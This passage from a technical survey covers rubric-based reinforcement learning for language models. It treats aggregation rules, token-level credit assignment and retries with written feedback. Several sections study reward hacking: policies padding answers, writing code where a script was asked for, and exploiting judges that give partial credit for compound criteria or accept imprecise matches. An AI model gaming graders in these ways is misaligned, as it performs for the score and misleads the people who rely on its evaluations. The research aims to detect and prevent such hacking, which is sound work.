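In dialogue, as in medicine, one overall score did nearly as well as ProRubric. In science, one score or a regrouping of the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The science criteria often require a specific derivation, so merely naming a topic earns little. In 195 of 300 tests, naming an item left the reward unchanged. A policy could still raise its reward by adding correct material that nobody had asked for, which made its answers less focused.

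The longer science answers were not clearly worse. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the answer from the model trained on the weighted sum in 262 of 300 pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model's answer. On ResearchQA, which tests how thoroughly a model covers a research question, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1. Compensation is less of a problem when the user wants a long list.

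Writing improved under every rule, and the researchers don't know why. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains. With only four domains, the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's design.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A policy can also exploit the judge's mistakes, or satisfy a rubric that omits something important. To separate these problems, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two judges. They compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both domains.

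Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified criteria for which the policy had newly received credit. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the policy gains credit on 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects the credit for 39, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
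| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the new credit late in training was undeserved. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed much the same course. HealthBench scores also peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain, while the training reward kept rising. With the stronger judge, HealthBench scores held up until the end of training.

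Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three types. The museum prompt could produce all three:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The judge checks that the objects come from different periods but overlooks that they must also come from different cultures.
- **Treating something implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The judge credits an account of an object's mysterious origins that the answer never gives, because the object is well known to be mysterious.
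- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts any paragraph about ancient Rome as an account of the cup's historical significance.

The weaker judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the stronger one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Judges tend to accept a compound criterion when only part of it is met, which is a problem for conjunctive groups because each group is a compound criterion. Grouping still helped in medicine, but its success depends on the judge enforcing every part.

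Using a stronger judge in training didn't close the gap between the rubric and overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel compare medical answers from the model before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

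The rubrics may explain part of this reversal. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, disclaimer or heading. Less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long. These are correlations from single training runs, so they don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

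The judges without the rubric also had named criteria. They were instructed to score five dimensions, including conciseness, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Other instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the untrained model, although all three judges favored it overall.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to omissions in the rubric, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* emphasises the weighted sum. A further experiment in that paper suggests both matter. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Under a weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did from regrouping the original criteria. ProRubric reached 43.1 with the extra criterion.

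The extra criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness test measures, so some improvement was likely. But its verdicts were surprisingly unreliable. A stronger judge reviewed a sample of the failures reported under the criterion for the untrained model's answers and found 52% of them unwarranted. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging long answers. A reward can therefore improve training even if the stated reason for a failure is often wrong.

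### Vetoes against known hacks

A fixed rubric can't anticipate every hack, so CARE, a method from Li and colleagues, has a judge revise the rubric during training. For each prompt, the judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the original rubric. If the policy appears to have exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a constraint with a veto. Otherwise, it looks for the most important difference in quality and makes the rubric more demanding.

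In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the answer be a script. The policy wrote Python code. The judge then added a requirement that the script be for a broadcast. Here, the judge that maintains the rubric receives the attributed signal, and the policy still receives only a number.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on three tests of how well models respond to instructions. "Repairs" means the judge fixed exploited criteria but didn't otherwise make the rubric more demanding.

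| Training method | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Repairs, with new constraints averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Repairs, with vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Repairs, with vetoes but no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Vetoes scored one or two points higher than averaging, as the compensation argument implies they should. Most of CARE's improvement on Arena-Hard came from a separate change, which made the rubric more demanding.

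The version without a reference answer shows the danger of a wrong reason. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about hacking when it had a reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it didn't. On two of the three tests, the model trained without the reference scored lower than the one trained on a fixed rubric. Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies the effect of a badly specified constraint.

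Generic anti-hacking criteria helped only temporarily. With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against GPT-4.1's answers peaked at around step 100. Two generic criteria made training more stable, but the win rate began to fall after about step 220. Only full CARE kept improving for all 300 steps.

### Rubric dropout and stricter checks

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the criteria as written but make each one a less predictable source of reward. At every training step, they randomly remove 30% or 50% of the criteria for each prompt. All answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable.

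On average, removing criteria at random only rescales an answer's lead over its group, and GRPO's normalisation largely cancels the rescaling. The main effect is noise. Before normalisation, the variance it adds to an answer's advantage is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where f is the fraction removed and δ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict. Suppose one answer leads by a full point on a single criterion with weight 4, and another leads by a full point on each of four criteria with weight 1. Both have a total lead of 4, but at f = 0.5 the variance is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. In theory, this makes it harder to learn a trick that satisfies a single criterion than to learn a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition for the method, not as an established explanation.

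They trained Qwen3 models against GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and checked the results with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the 8B model, removing half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical score slightly worse than using the full rubric, as did a method that gives extra weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group.

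The medical gains may be noise. The largest was for the 4B model, which scored 26.2 with half the criteria dropped and 23.2 with the full rubric, but a repeat of the dropout run scored 23.1. Most other settings had only one run. The 7-point gain in science is harder to dismiss as noise, but even with dropout the policy fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it.

Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. The ordinary 8B science run peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. A developer who can have a stronger judge evaluate the model every 20 steps, as Yang and colleagues did, could keep the best checkpoint, so dropout is more useful to developers who can't tell when to stop.

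Dropout may also remove a criterion but leave a near-copy in place, so a trick still earns credit. Removing similar criteria together improved late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, although most of these comparisons also come from single runs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* targets both judge errors and compensation on questions about images. When a program can check a criterion, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the answer, without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. A language model judges the remaining criteria from text alone, so it can't solve the problem from the image and credit the answer with its own solution. The reward is zero if the answer fails an essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more.

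Compared with checking only the final answer, this method raised average scores on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2, depending on the training data. But the method changed the rubric, the checks and the aggregation rule all at once, so these gains can't be attributed to the veto.

In a separate, more informative test of the judge, its verdicts on ordinary answers were about 95% accurate with or without the program. On answers designed to fool it, the judge gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time with the program and 21.2% without it. Letting the judge see the correct values raised that rate to 22.4%. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor measure of how easily a policy could exploit a judge.

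### Named criteria and single scores

The medical experiment is the closest comparison of itemised verdicts with a single score, and appropriateness was 10.7 points higher with the single score. But training on the single score still cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 36.7 and made answers more than three times as long. Yang and colleagues note that earlier research found the same rise and fall in quality with learned reward models, which also give each answer one score. The Constitutional AI policy that began adding stock reassurances was also trained on a single score.

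The judges without rubrics in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues don't settle the matter either. They detected a decline that the rubric missed, but no policy had been trained against them. A policy trained against them might learn to exploit their weaknesses too.

Separate verdicts make hacking easier to diagnose. Mahmoud and colleagues could measure undeserved credit for each criterion, and CARE's judge could repair the criterion the policy had exploited. A developer could keep separate verdicts in the logs and train on a coarser reward, though this would require extra judging if one call can't produce both.

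A fair comparison would train the same starting model in three ways, using the same prompts and the same judge. The reward would be the sum of separate verdicts in the first version, a single score from the judge with the criteria in the second, and a single score from the judge without the criteria in the third. The medical experiment lacks the third version, which is needed to test whether naming criteria makes a reward easier to game.

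The comparison should also control for training pressure, ideally by comparing the policies after they have drifted equally far from the starting model. Matching the number of steps isn't enough, because a coarse reward may leave more groups with nothing to learn from. People who haven't seen the rubric should judge the answers, and each version would need several runs. Repeating the test with a developer who repairs the reward during training would also be useful, since being able to find and fix a faulty criterion may be the main advantage of naming it.

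## Assigning credit for each criterion within a response

A sum, a veto and a conjunctive group all reduce the judge's verdicts to one number per response, so the update can't use the verdict on each criterion separately.

An example with two equally weighted criteria shows the loss. Suppose half the answers in a group meet the museum requirement on cultures and half meet the one on mysterious origins, so the average reward is 0.5. An answer that explains the origins well but includes two Roman objects also earns 0.5, so its advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Scored separately, the same answer has an advantage of +0.25 on origins and −0.25 on cultures. A learner that used these two values separately could make the accounts of origins more likely and the second Roman object less likely.

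This problem differs from that of a group with identical rewards. Other answers in the group may score 0 or 1, so the group looks useful in the training logs even though this answer contributes nothing. Jia and colleagues suspected that algorithmic limits of this kind explain the practical advantage of step labels.

### How CoCA keeps the credits apart

CoCA, which Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026, delays the addition until it has decided which tokens each verdict concerns. It starts by splitting the response's advantage into signed credits. For response i and criterion j,

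$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j}{P}\,\big(z_{ij} - \bar z_j\big)$$

where z is the judge's verdict, z̄ is the average verdict in the group, s is the criterion's point value and P is the total of the rubric's positive point values. The credits add up exactly to the response's advantage, because CoCA uses the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

CoCA then finds the relevant tokens. It takes the two criteria with the largest credits, positive or negative, and adds each in turn to the prompt as an instruction to satisfy the requirement or avoid the mistake. The model processes its existing answer again with each new prompt, and at every position CoCA compares the probabilities of possible next tokens with and without the criterion. It measures the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to ln 2, about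 0.69.

For a response of T tokens, these differences d become weights:

$$\omega_{ij,t} = \frac{T\,e^{\beta d_{ij,t}}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{\beta d_{ij,u}}}$$

The weights average 1, and β controls how concentrated they are. At β = 5, the setting for medicine, no token can get more than 32 times the weight of another. Each token's advantage is then

$$\hat A_{i,t} = A_i + \sum_{j \in S_i} A_{ij}\,(\omega_{ij,t} - 1)$$

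where S contains the two selected criteria. The remaining criteria keep their uniform credit.

Suppose half the tokens in the museum answer introduce the objects and the other half discuss their origins. If each criterion has a weight of 1.6 on its own half and 0.4 on the other, the tokens about origins get 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.3, and the tokens introducing the objects get −0.3. The average is still zero, but the policy now learns from both verdicts.

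CoCA compares probabilities only to decide where credit goes. A large shift means that the criterion matters at that point, whether or not the model chose well, and the judge's verdict determines whether the credit is positive or negative. Self-distillation instead trains the model to imitate its own predictions made with the feedback in view. CoCA uses the criterion's text only to help locate the relevant tokens, and the criterion's name never enters the update itself.

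### What uniform credit discards

Zhu and colleagues also work out how much information uniform credit throws away. Imagine an ideal allocation C*, which gives every token the right credit for every criterion and averages A for each criterion over the response. Replacing it with uniform credit causes a mean squared error of

$$\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{j}\sum_{t}\big(C^*_{j,t} - A_{ij}\big)^2 = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}_t\big(C^*_{j,t}\big)$$

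The loss is therefore how much each criterion's ideal credit varies from token to token. A criterion about overall tone might lose little, while one that depends on a single phrase loses a lot. Adding up the criteria loses more, because credits that sum to zero cancel out. Where a token's ideal credit has the opposite sign to the response's total, uniform training pushes the token in the wrong direction.

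This doesn't show that CoCA comes close to the ideal allocation, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it puts less credit on irrelevant tokens than uniform training does. The average divergence of the relevant tokens must exceed that of the rest by some gap Δ, and β must be less than 8Δ/b², where b is the range of divergences in the response.

To test the first condition, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra mark the relevant words in 1,000 criterion-response pairs, and checked 200 of them by hand. The marked words had the higher average in 988 pairs, but the signal was often weak. The average was at least twice as high in only 47% of the medical pairs and 62% of the scientific ones. This test doesn't cover the limit on β, which can be hard to meet. With β = 5 and a range of 0.4, the gap would have to exceed 0.1.

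Omissions are hard for this method to handle, as they are for human annotators. If the museum answer never discusses the objects' origins, it has no faulty passage to receive the negative credit. The weights must still average 1, so the credit goes to whichever tokens the criterion would have changed most, which may or may not be where the missing account should have started.

### Results on medical and scientific questions

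Zhu and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on about 18,000 medical and 18,000 scientific questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. They sampled eight answers per prompt and trained for 400 steps. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks and includes two control versions of CoCA.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3 |
| Ordinary rubric rewards (uniform credit) | 60.3 |
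| CoCA | 64.5 |
| One set of token weights shared by all criteria | 61.7 |
| CoCA's weights shuffled among the tokens | 53.1 |

Conflicting credits were common. In 54.6% of medical responses and 50.4% of scientific ones, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the response's advantage. Ordinary training would have pushed all the tokens in those responses in the same direction.

The researchers also compared verdicts on the same test questions before and after training. The correction rate is the share of initially failed criteria that the trained model met, and the regression rate is the share of initially met criteria that it failed.

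| | Ordinary rubric rewards | CoCA |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate, medicine | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| Correction rate, science | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| Regression rate, medicine | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Regression rate, science | 9.5% | 7.6% |

CoCA fixed more failures and did less damage to what the model already got right, as one would expect if it were assigning credit to the right tokens.

The 4.2-point gain in the average is much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.2 points over three seeds. The gain was still 3.4 points when a different judge scored the same answers. It was 4.1 points for Qwen3-4B but 1.3 for Olmo3-7B, a model from another family. Zhu and colleagues chose the best-scoring β separately for medicine and science, which may make CoCA look slightly better than it is.

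A bigger worry is that CoCA's gains come from longer answers. Its medical answers became substantially longer than those from ordinary rubric training, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a medical policy can gain rubric points by saying more while serving the user less well. But length can't explain all of the gains. In science, CoCA's answers were shorter than those from ordinary rubric training during the second half of training. CoCA also scored higher on two multiple-choice tests, where naming extra items earns nothing: 77.6 against 73.8 on MedQA, which uses questions from medical board exams, and 54.4 against 51.6 on GPQA-Diamond.

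CoCA's extra computation lengthened a training step only slightly, from 336 to 349 seconds, because most of that time is spent writing and judging answers.

### Credit on the wrong tokens

The shuffled control is the most informative part of the experiment. For each response, the researchers shuffled every criterion's weights across token positions in the same random order. The response therefore had the same collection of token advantages as under CoCA, but on the wrong tokens. The resulting model scored 53.1, which is 7.2 points below the model trained with uniform credit and 2.2 below the model before any training.

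Misplaced credit was therefore worse than no localisation. This is probably because uniform credit is still right on average, making good answers more likely as wholes and leaving answers unchanged when their credits cancel. Shuffling the weights stops those credits from cancelling, so training raises and lowers the probabilities of arbitrary tokens. A developer who isn't confident about where a fault is may do better to spread the credit evenly.

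This control tests the effect of a wrong location, though, not a wrong criterion name. Every verdict still had the correct sign and was attached to the correct criterion. If a judge counted the museum answer's repeated culture as a failure of the requirement for mysterious origins, CoCA would use that requirement's text to search for relevant tokens, even though the negative credit belonged to another criterion. To measure the damage, an experimenter could swap the criteria's texts before the relevance step and leave the credits unchanged. The shuffled result suggests that the damage could be serious, but CoCA might still find roughly the right passage with the wrong name.

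The version of CoCA with shared weights averages the token weights of the selected criteria and applies the average to the response's total advantage. It scored 1.4 points higher than uniform credit, so it helps somewhat to know which tokens the rubric is about. Keeping the criteria separate, as the full method does, added another 2.8 points. CoRT, an earlier method that also redistributes one total over the tokens, averaged 60.7, hardly better than uniform credit. In both CoRT and the shared-weights version, every token's advantage has the same sign as the total, and is zero when the total is zero.

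### Normalising each reward separately

An approach that takes less compute is to change how the rewards are combined, without assigning separate credit to individual tokens. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each component of the reward within the group before adding them, whereas GRPO adds them first. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch. With two yes/no rewards and two responses, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, while GDPO makes the advantages twice as large in the second case.

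GDPO can also distinguish responses that have the same total reward, which GRPO would treat alike. Suppose one answer in eight meets criterion A and four in eight meet criterion B. An answer that meets only A gets +2.65 for meeting A and −1 for failing B, or +1.65 altogether. An answer that meets only B gets −0.38 for failing A and +1 for meeting B, or +0.62 altogether.

But GDPO doesn't solve the cancellation problem. When half the group meets each criterion, the museum answer gets +1 for its origins and −1 for its cultures, which still sum to zero. The same thing happens in the paper's own example, where three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would yield non-zero advantages. The separate advantages are non-zero, but they are exact opposites, so they cancel when the method adds them.

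GDPO's measured gains come from tasks with only two or three rewards. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. With GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 29.4% of problems on AIME, a maths competition, compared with 23.1% with GRPO, and it went over the length limit less often. GDPO needs no extra judging or extra passes through the model.

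In one tool-calling control, which simply left out the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the required format and scored 0% on it. CoCA also leaves out this division but trained without trouble. The difference may lie in the reward scales, since correctness could change the tool-calling reward by up to six points and format by only one.

*Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) uses GDPO to combine seven rewards for a model that answers questions about images and video, then multiplies the result by token weights, which are larger for passages that cite visual evidence and smaller for filler such as "maybe". These weights can't be negative, so they can't give two passages in one answer opposite credit.

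### Letting the judge or the compiler point to the place

Programming offered an early way to locate failures automatically. In *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter model to write Python and used the error message from each failed run to decide where to apply an extra penalty. The type of error determined how far they relied on the reported location. They penalized the reported line for an undefined name or an out-of-range index, but the whole program for a timeout or runaway recursion, since the fault then probably lay in the program's logic. They applied no extra penalty for errors that were too hard to locate, such as bad indentation.

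Adding this penalty to a single reward for the whole program raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 1.37% to 1.41%. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the share rose from 18.3% to 19.3%. The full method mostly reduced crashes, since an error message can only locate a mistake that causes an error. Programs that ran but gave wrong answers became more common, because many programs that used to crash now ran.

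For agents, a judge can do the pointing. *DRACO* uses the steps that its judge cites to distribute credit over the run. A step's quality Q is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it. If the run has a positive advantage, the step's weight w is Q, and if the advantage is negative, w is 1 − Q. Every token in step j then gets the advantage

$$a_j = A_i\,\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where n is the number of tokens in the step and N is the number in all steps. Take three steps of equal length with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. In a run with an advantage of +1, they get +2, +1 and 0. In a run with an advantage of −1, they get 0, −1 and −2. A bad step in a good run gets no reinforcement, but the update doesn't discourage it either, and a run with zero advantage still contributes nothing.

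The experiments used Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, where an agent works with simulated apps. The untrained model completed 69.4% of the standard test tasks. The table shows the results with and without step credit.

| Rubric | Without step credit | With step credit |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rubric for all tasks | 81.1% | 81.9% |
| A rubric written for each task during training | 82.1% | 85.3% |

Step credit helped much more when the criteria were specific to the task. On harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, it raised completion from 59.3% to 61.5% with specific rubrics but lowered it from 60.5% to 59.4% with the fixed one. The researchers' explanation is that a general criterion gives the judge little reason to cite one step rather than another. That is plausible, but they repeated only the evaluations, not the training, so differences of one to three points could be due to chance. Even training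 on random rewards raised the standard score to 74.0%.

The judge, GPT-5.4, cost $1,607 per 100 training steps, including writing and scoring the rubrics. Using the model being trained as its own judge cut this to $316, but task completion fell to 81.1%, the same as with a fixed rubric and no step credit. The paper acknowledges that better task results don't prove that credit went to the right steps. A shuffled control like CoCA's would help test whether it did.

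*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that checks about seven criteria for each answer to a question about an image and quotes the sentence that supports each verdict. A program finds that sentence in the answer by approximate matching, and the criterion's credit then applies to every token from the start of the answer to the end of the sentence. Later text gets none of it, which makes sense because it can't have affected the sentence. But the beginning of the answer receives credit from nearly every criterion, so positive and negative credits can cancel there.

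Training on final answers alone gave an average of 66.25 across four general and academic scores. Adding the rubric as a single reward raised the average to 67.74. Normalising each criterion separately and limiting its credit to the quoted sentence and the text before it raised the average to 68.04. Tian and colleagues point out that this last gain of 0.30 points reflects both changes together. In this experiment, most of the gain (1.49 of 1.79 points) came from including criteria in the reward, not from assigning credit for each one.

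### Rubrics that the policy writes about its own runs

In *Using Experience Twice* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy also writes the criteria. After eight attempts at a task, it reads them all and writes four rubrics of five to eight criteria each, without seeing which attempts succeeded. A separate model scores every attempt on every criterion, producing 160 to 256 verdicts per task. The method, ORSD, keeps the rubric whose scores best match the ranking of the attempts by reward.

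ORSD then asks how much more or less likely each token would have been with the chosen rubric in the prompt, and adds a small correction to the ordinary advantage:

$$A^{\text{token}}_{i,t} = A_i + 0.01\,\big[\log \pi(y_{i,t}\mid \text{rubric}, \ldots) - \log \pi(y_{i,t}\mid \ldots)\big]$$

In ORSD, a token that the rubric makes twice as likely gains about 0.007. The sign of this correction depends on whether the rubric makes the token more or less likely, so a token can gain even if the attempt failed the criterion. In CoCA, the judge's verdict determines the sign of the credit. When Zhu and colleagues based CoCA's token weights on a signed likelihood ratio like ORSD's, the average fell to 54.2. ORSD may avoid this problem because its correction is small compared with the advantage from actual success or failure.

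On WebShop, a simulated online shop, ORSD raised the success rate from 55.4% to 63.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 66.2% to 77.1% for a 4-billion-parameter one. It needed no extra attempts at the task, only the extra writing and judging. Rubrics written once before training gave 58.2% and 72.3%, so updating them seems to help.

Two other controls give a rough idea of the noise. In one, the policy wrote a single rubric and used it. In the other, it wrote four and picked one at random, which should work equally well. The success rates were 60.9% and 59.6% for the smaller model, and 67.6% and 69.9% for the larger one. Choosing the rubric by how well it matched the rewards therefore made a convincing difference for the larger model, but the smaller model's gain of two or three points is less certain.

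Matching the rewards is also a limited test of a rubric. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it favours criteria that separate good runs from bad ones, but these don't necessarily identify the decision responsible for the outcome. One criterion in a saved rubric for buying a woman's top was whether the agent had started the purchase. Runs that never buy anything fail, so this criterion tracks success well, but it doesn't show which earlier search went wrong.

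## Written feedback that the model reads

CoCA and ORSD put a criterion into the model's prompt to determine which tokens to credit, then convert the result into numbers. A model can also read why it failed and try again. Its weights don't change on a retry, so any improvement beyond chance has to come from the text in its prompt.

### Retries with and without a reason

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models use feedback on their failed attempts. A model attempts a task, receives feedback if it fails, and tries again with its earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt. The Seq@K score is the share of tasks the model solves within K attempts. The more common measure, Pass@K, allows K independent attempts with no feedback.

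One of their benchmarks tests domain reasoning, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion in a rubric. In one task, the model reviews a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. The researchers took the criteria that a model's first attempt failed and counted how many of them its best later attempt met. The table pools results from five models on 30 tasks each.

| What the model received after a failure | Failed criteria repaired |
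|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% |
| A bare failure verdict | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

Trying again alone repaired more than a third of the failures. Adding the bare verdict had no measurable effect (95% interval −11.5 to +5.8 points).

The third figure separates the effect of detail from the effect of attribution. The critic without the rubric did not beat the bare verdict by much, though it should have if any careful criticism helped. A critic that doesn't know what the judge is checking can write at length about things that don't affect the result.

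One task shows how hard the relevant criterion can be to guess. The model plays a strength coach for women, and a 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest training plan. The rubric requires a refusal that explicitly gives the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused but cited the netball team, which a critic without the rubric could easily accept. (Its actual critic had the rubric and asked probing questions, but the model still failed the criterion five times.)

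The critics also differed in style for two of the five models. The critic with the rubric gave those models direct instructions, while the critic without it asked questions. But both critics asked the other three models questions, and the critic with the rubric still led by 28 to 42 points.

The 73.8% is a reasonable measure of how a model performs when users know what they want and can explain what is missing. It doesn't measure what a model can do unaided, because feedback based on the rubric reveals part of the test. In 15 of 100 coding tasks, the tests called a function whose name wasn't in the prompt, so a model had to guess the name or learn it from the feedback. Yen and colleagues excluded these tasks from their main coding comparisons.

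### When a bare verdict is enough

The result was different for coding. The table shows how often four models solved a task within five attempts. Each cell gives the results for two sets of Python problems, MBPP Pro and then HumanEval Pro. The detailed feedback included at most two failed tests, with their expected and actual output.

| Model | Independent attempts | Bare verdict | Details of failed tests |
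|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7%, 35.8% | 80.7%, 61.7% | 98.5%, 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6%, 25.0% | 62.2%, 33.3% | 97.8%, 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3%, 34.2% | 58.5%, 37.5% | 77.0%, 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2%, 32.5% | 48.1%, 32.5% | 67.4%, 45.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 and 26 points from the bare verdict because it could reread its code and work out the fault itself. A programming problem usually specifies what the code should do, so a capable model can check its answer against the specification. Even so, Sonnet gained another 18 and 36 points from seeing the failed tests. On the domain-reasoning tasks, the bare verdict raised success by only about one point on average across six models.

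The ability to use feedback also seems distinct from the ability to succeed by trying repeatedly. Across 26 pairings of a model with a non-coding benchmark, the gain from extra independent attempts was almost uncorrelated (−0.08) with the gain from feedback.

### Revisions that break something else

A model can receive the right reason for a failure and still not act on it. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify 842 revisions that models made after specific feedback. It classified 44% as addressing all the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 22% as addressing none. A second model's classifications matched for 80% of a sample, though agreement was lower on domain reasoning.

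Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

Many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that an earlier attempt had met. On the podcast task, GPT-5.2's first attempt failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16. The second failed 8, 11 and 16, the third failed 4 and 16, and the fourth failed only 4. The fifth fixed 4 but broke 11 again, so GPT-5.2 never passed the task.

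In the domain-reasoning runs, only about 2% of the criteria met at first failed in the best later attempt. But if each of 17 satisfied criteria has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one will fail is 29%.

Telling the model what already passes doesn't fully prevent this. On AdvancedIF, a test of complex instruction following, models received the verdict on every criterion and still broke some they had already met. They usually recovered, though. Seven models solved 93% to 100% of the tasks within five attempts, compared with 50% to 83% when the attempts were independent.

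Models often seem to need their earlier attempts for this work. Replacing them with a summary lowered success by 6.1 points on domain reasoning and 14.4 points on HealthBench, but made little difference in coding or on AdvancedIF.

### Copying a failure or reading about it

A small model can also copy an old attempt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When an agent makes a faulty call to a software tool, the surrounding program usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript, then asks the model to continue. Gumaan measured the probability that the model would write the same call again, both before and after the program added these to the transcript.

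In a simulated office with 12 tools, recording that a call had failed made all six models more likely to repeat it. The average probability of choosing the failed call from four candidates rose from 6% to 54%. The model's most likely output matched the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, up from none.

The models might have misunderstood the error message, or they might have copied the call because it was in front of them. To separate these explanations, Gumaan added a version of the transcript in which a neutral message, "Call recorded", followed the same call. If C is the transcript before the call and a is the failed call, the two effects are

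$$\text{copying} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral}) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\text{message} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{error}) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})$$

In the simulated office, copying raised the log-probability of repeating the call by 14.5 on average, and the error message raised it by another 2.8, so copying accounted for 83% of the total increase. The message may have made repetition more likely by naming the tool and its argument again. In a second test, with Python programs and real error output, the message made repetition slightly less likely, but copying still had a far larger effect.

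Making the error message shorter or more detailed barely changed repetition. Quoting the failed call a second time inside the message increased it. Replacing the call with a description of the failure, or with a note that only said attempt 1 had failed, removed most of the effect. Giving the reason for the failure therefore did little to stop repetition, though a model may still need the reason to write a correct call.

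Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks on its own, always choosing its most likely next token.

| Treatment of a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in the transcript | 42% | 31% |
| Keep it and add an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replace it with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Delete it and its error message | 33% | 80% |
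| Keep it but block the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failure led to the most repeated mistakes because it restored the prompt that had produced the original error. A model that always picks its most likely output will then make the same mistake again. Random sampling would weaken this effect.

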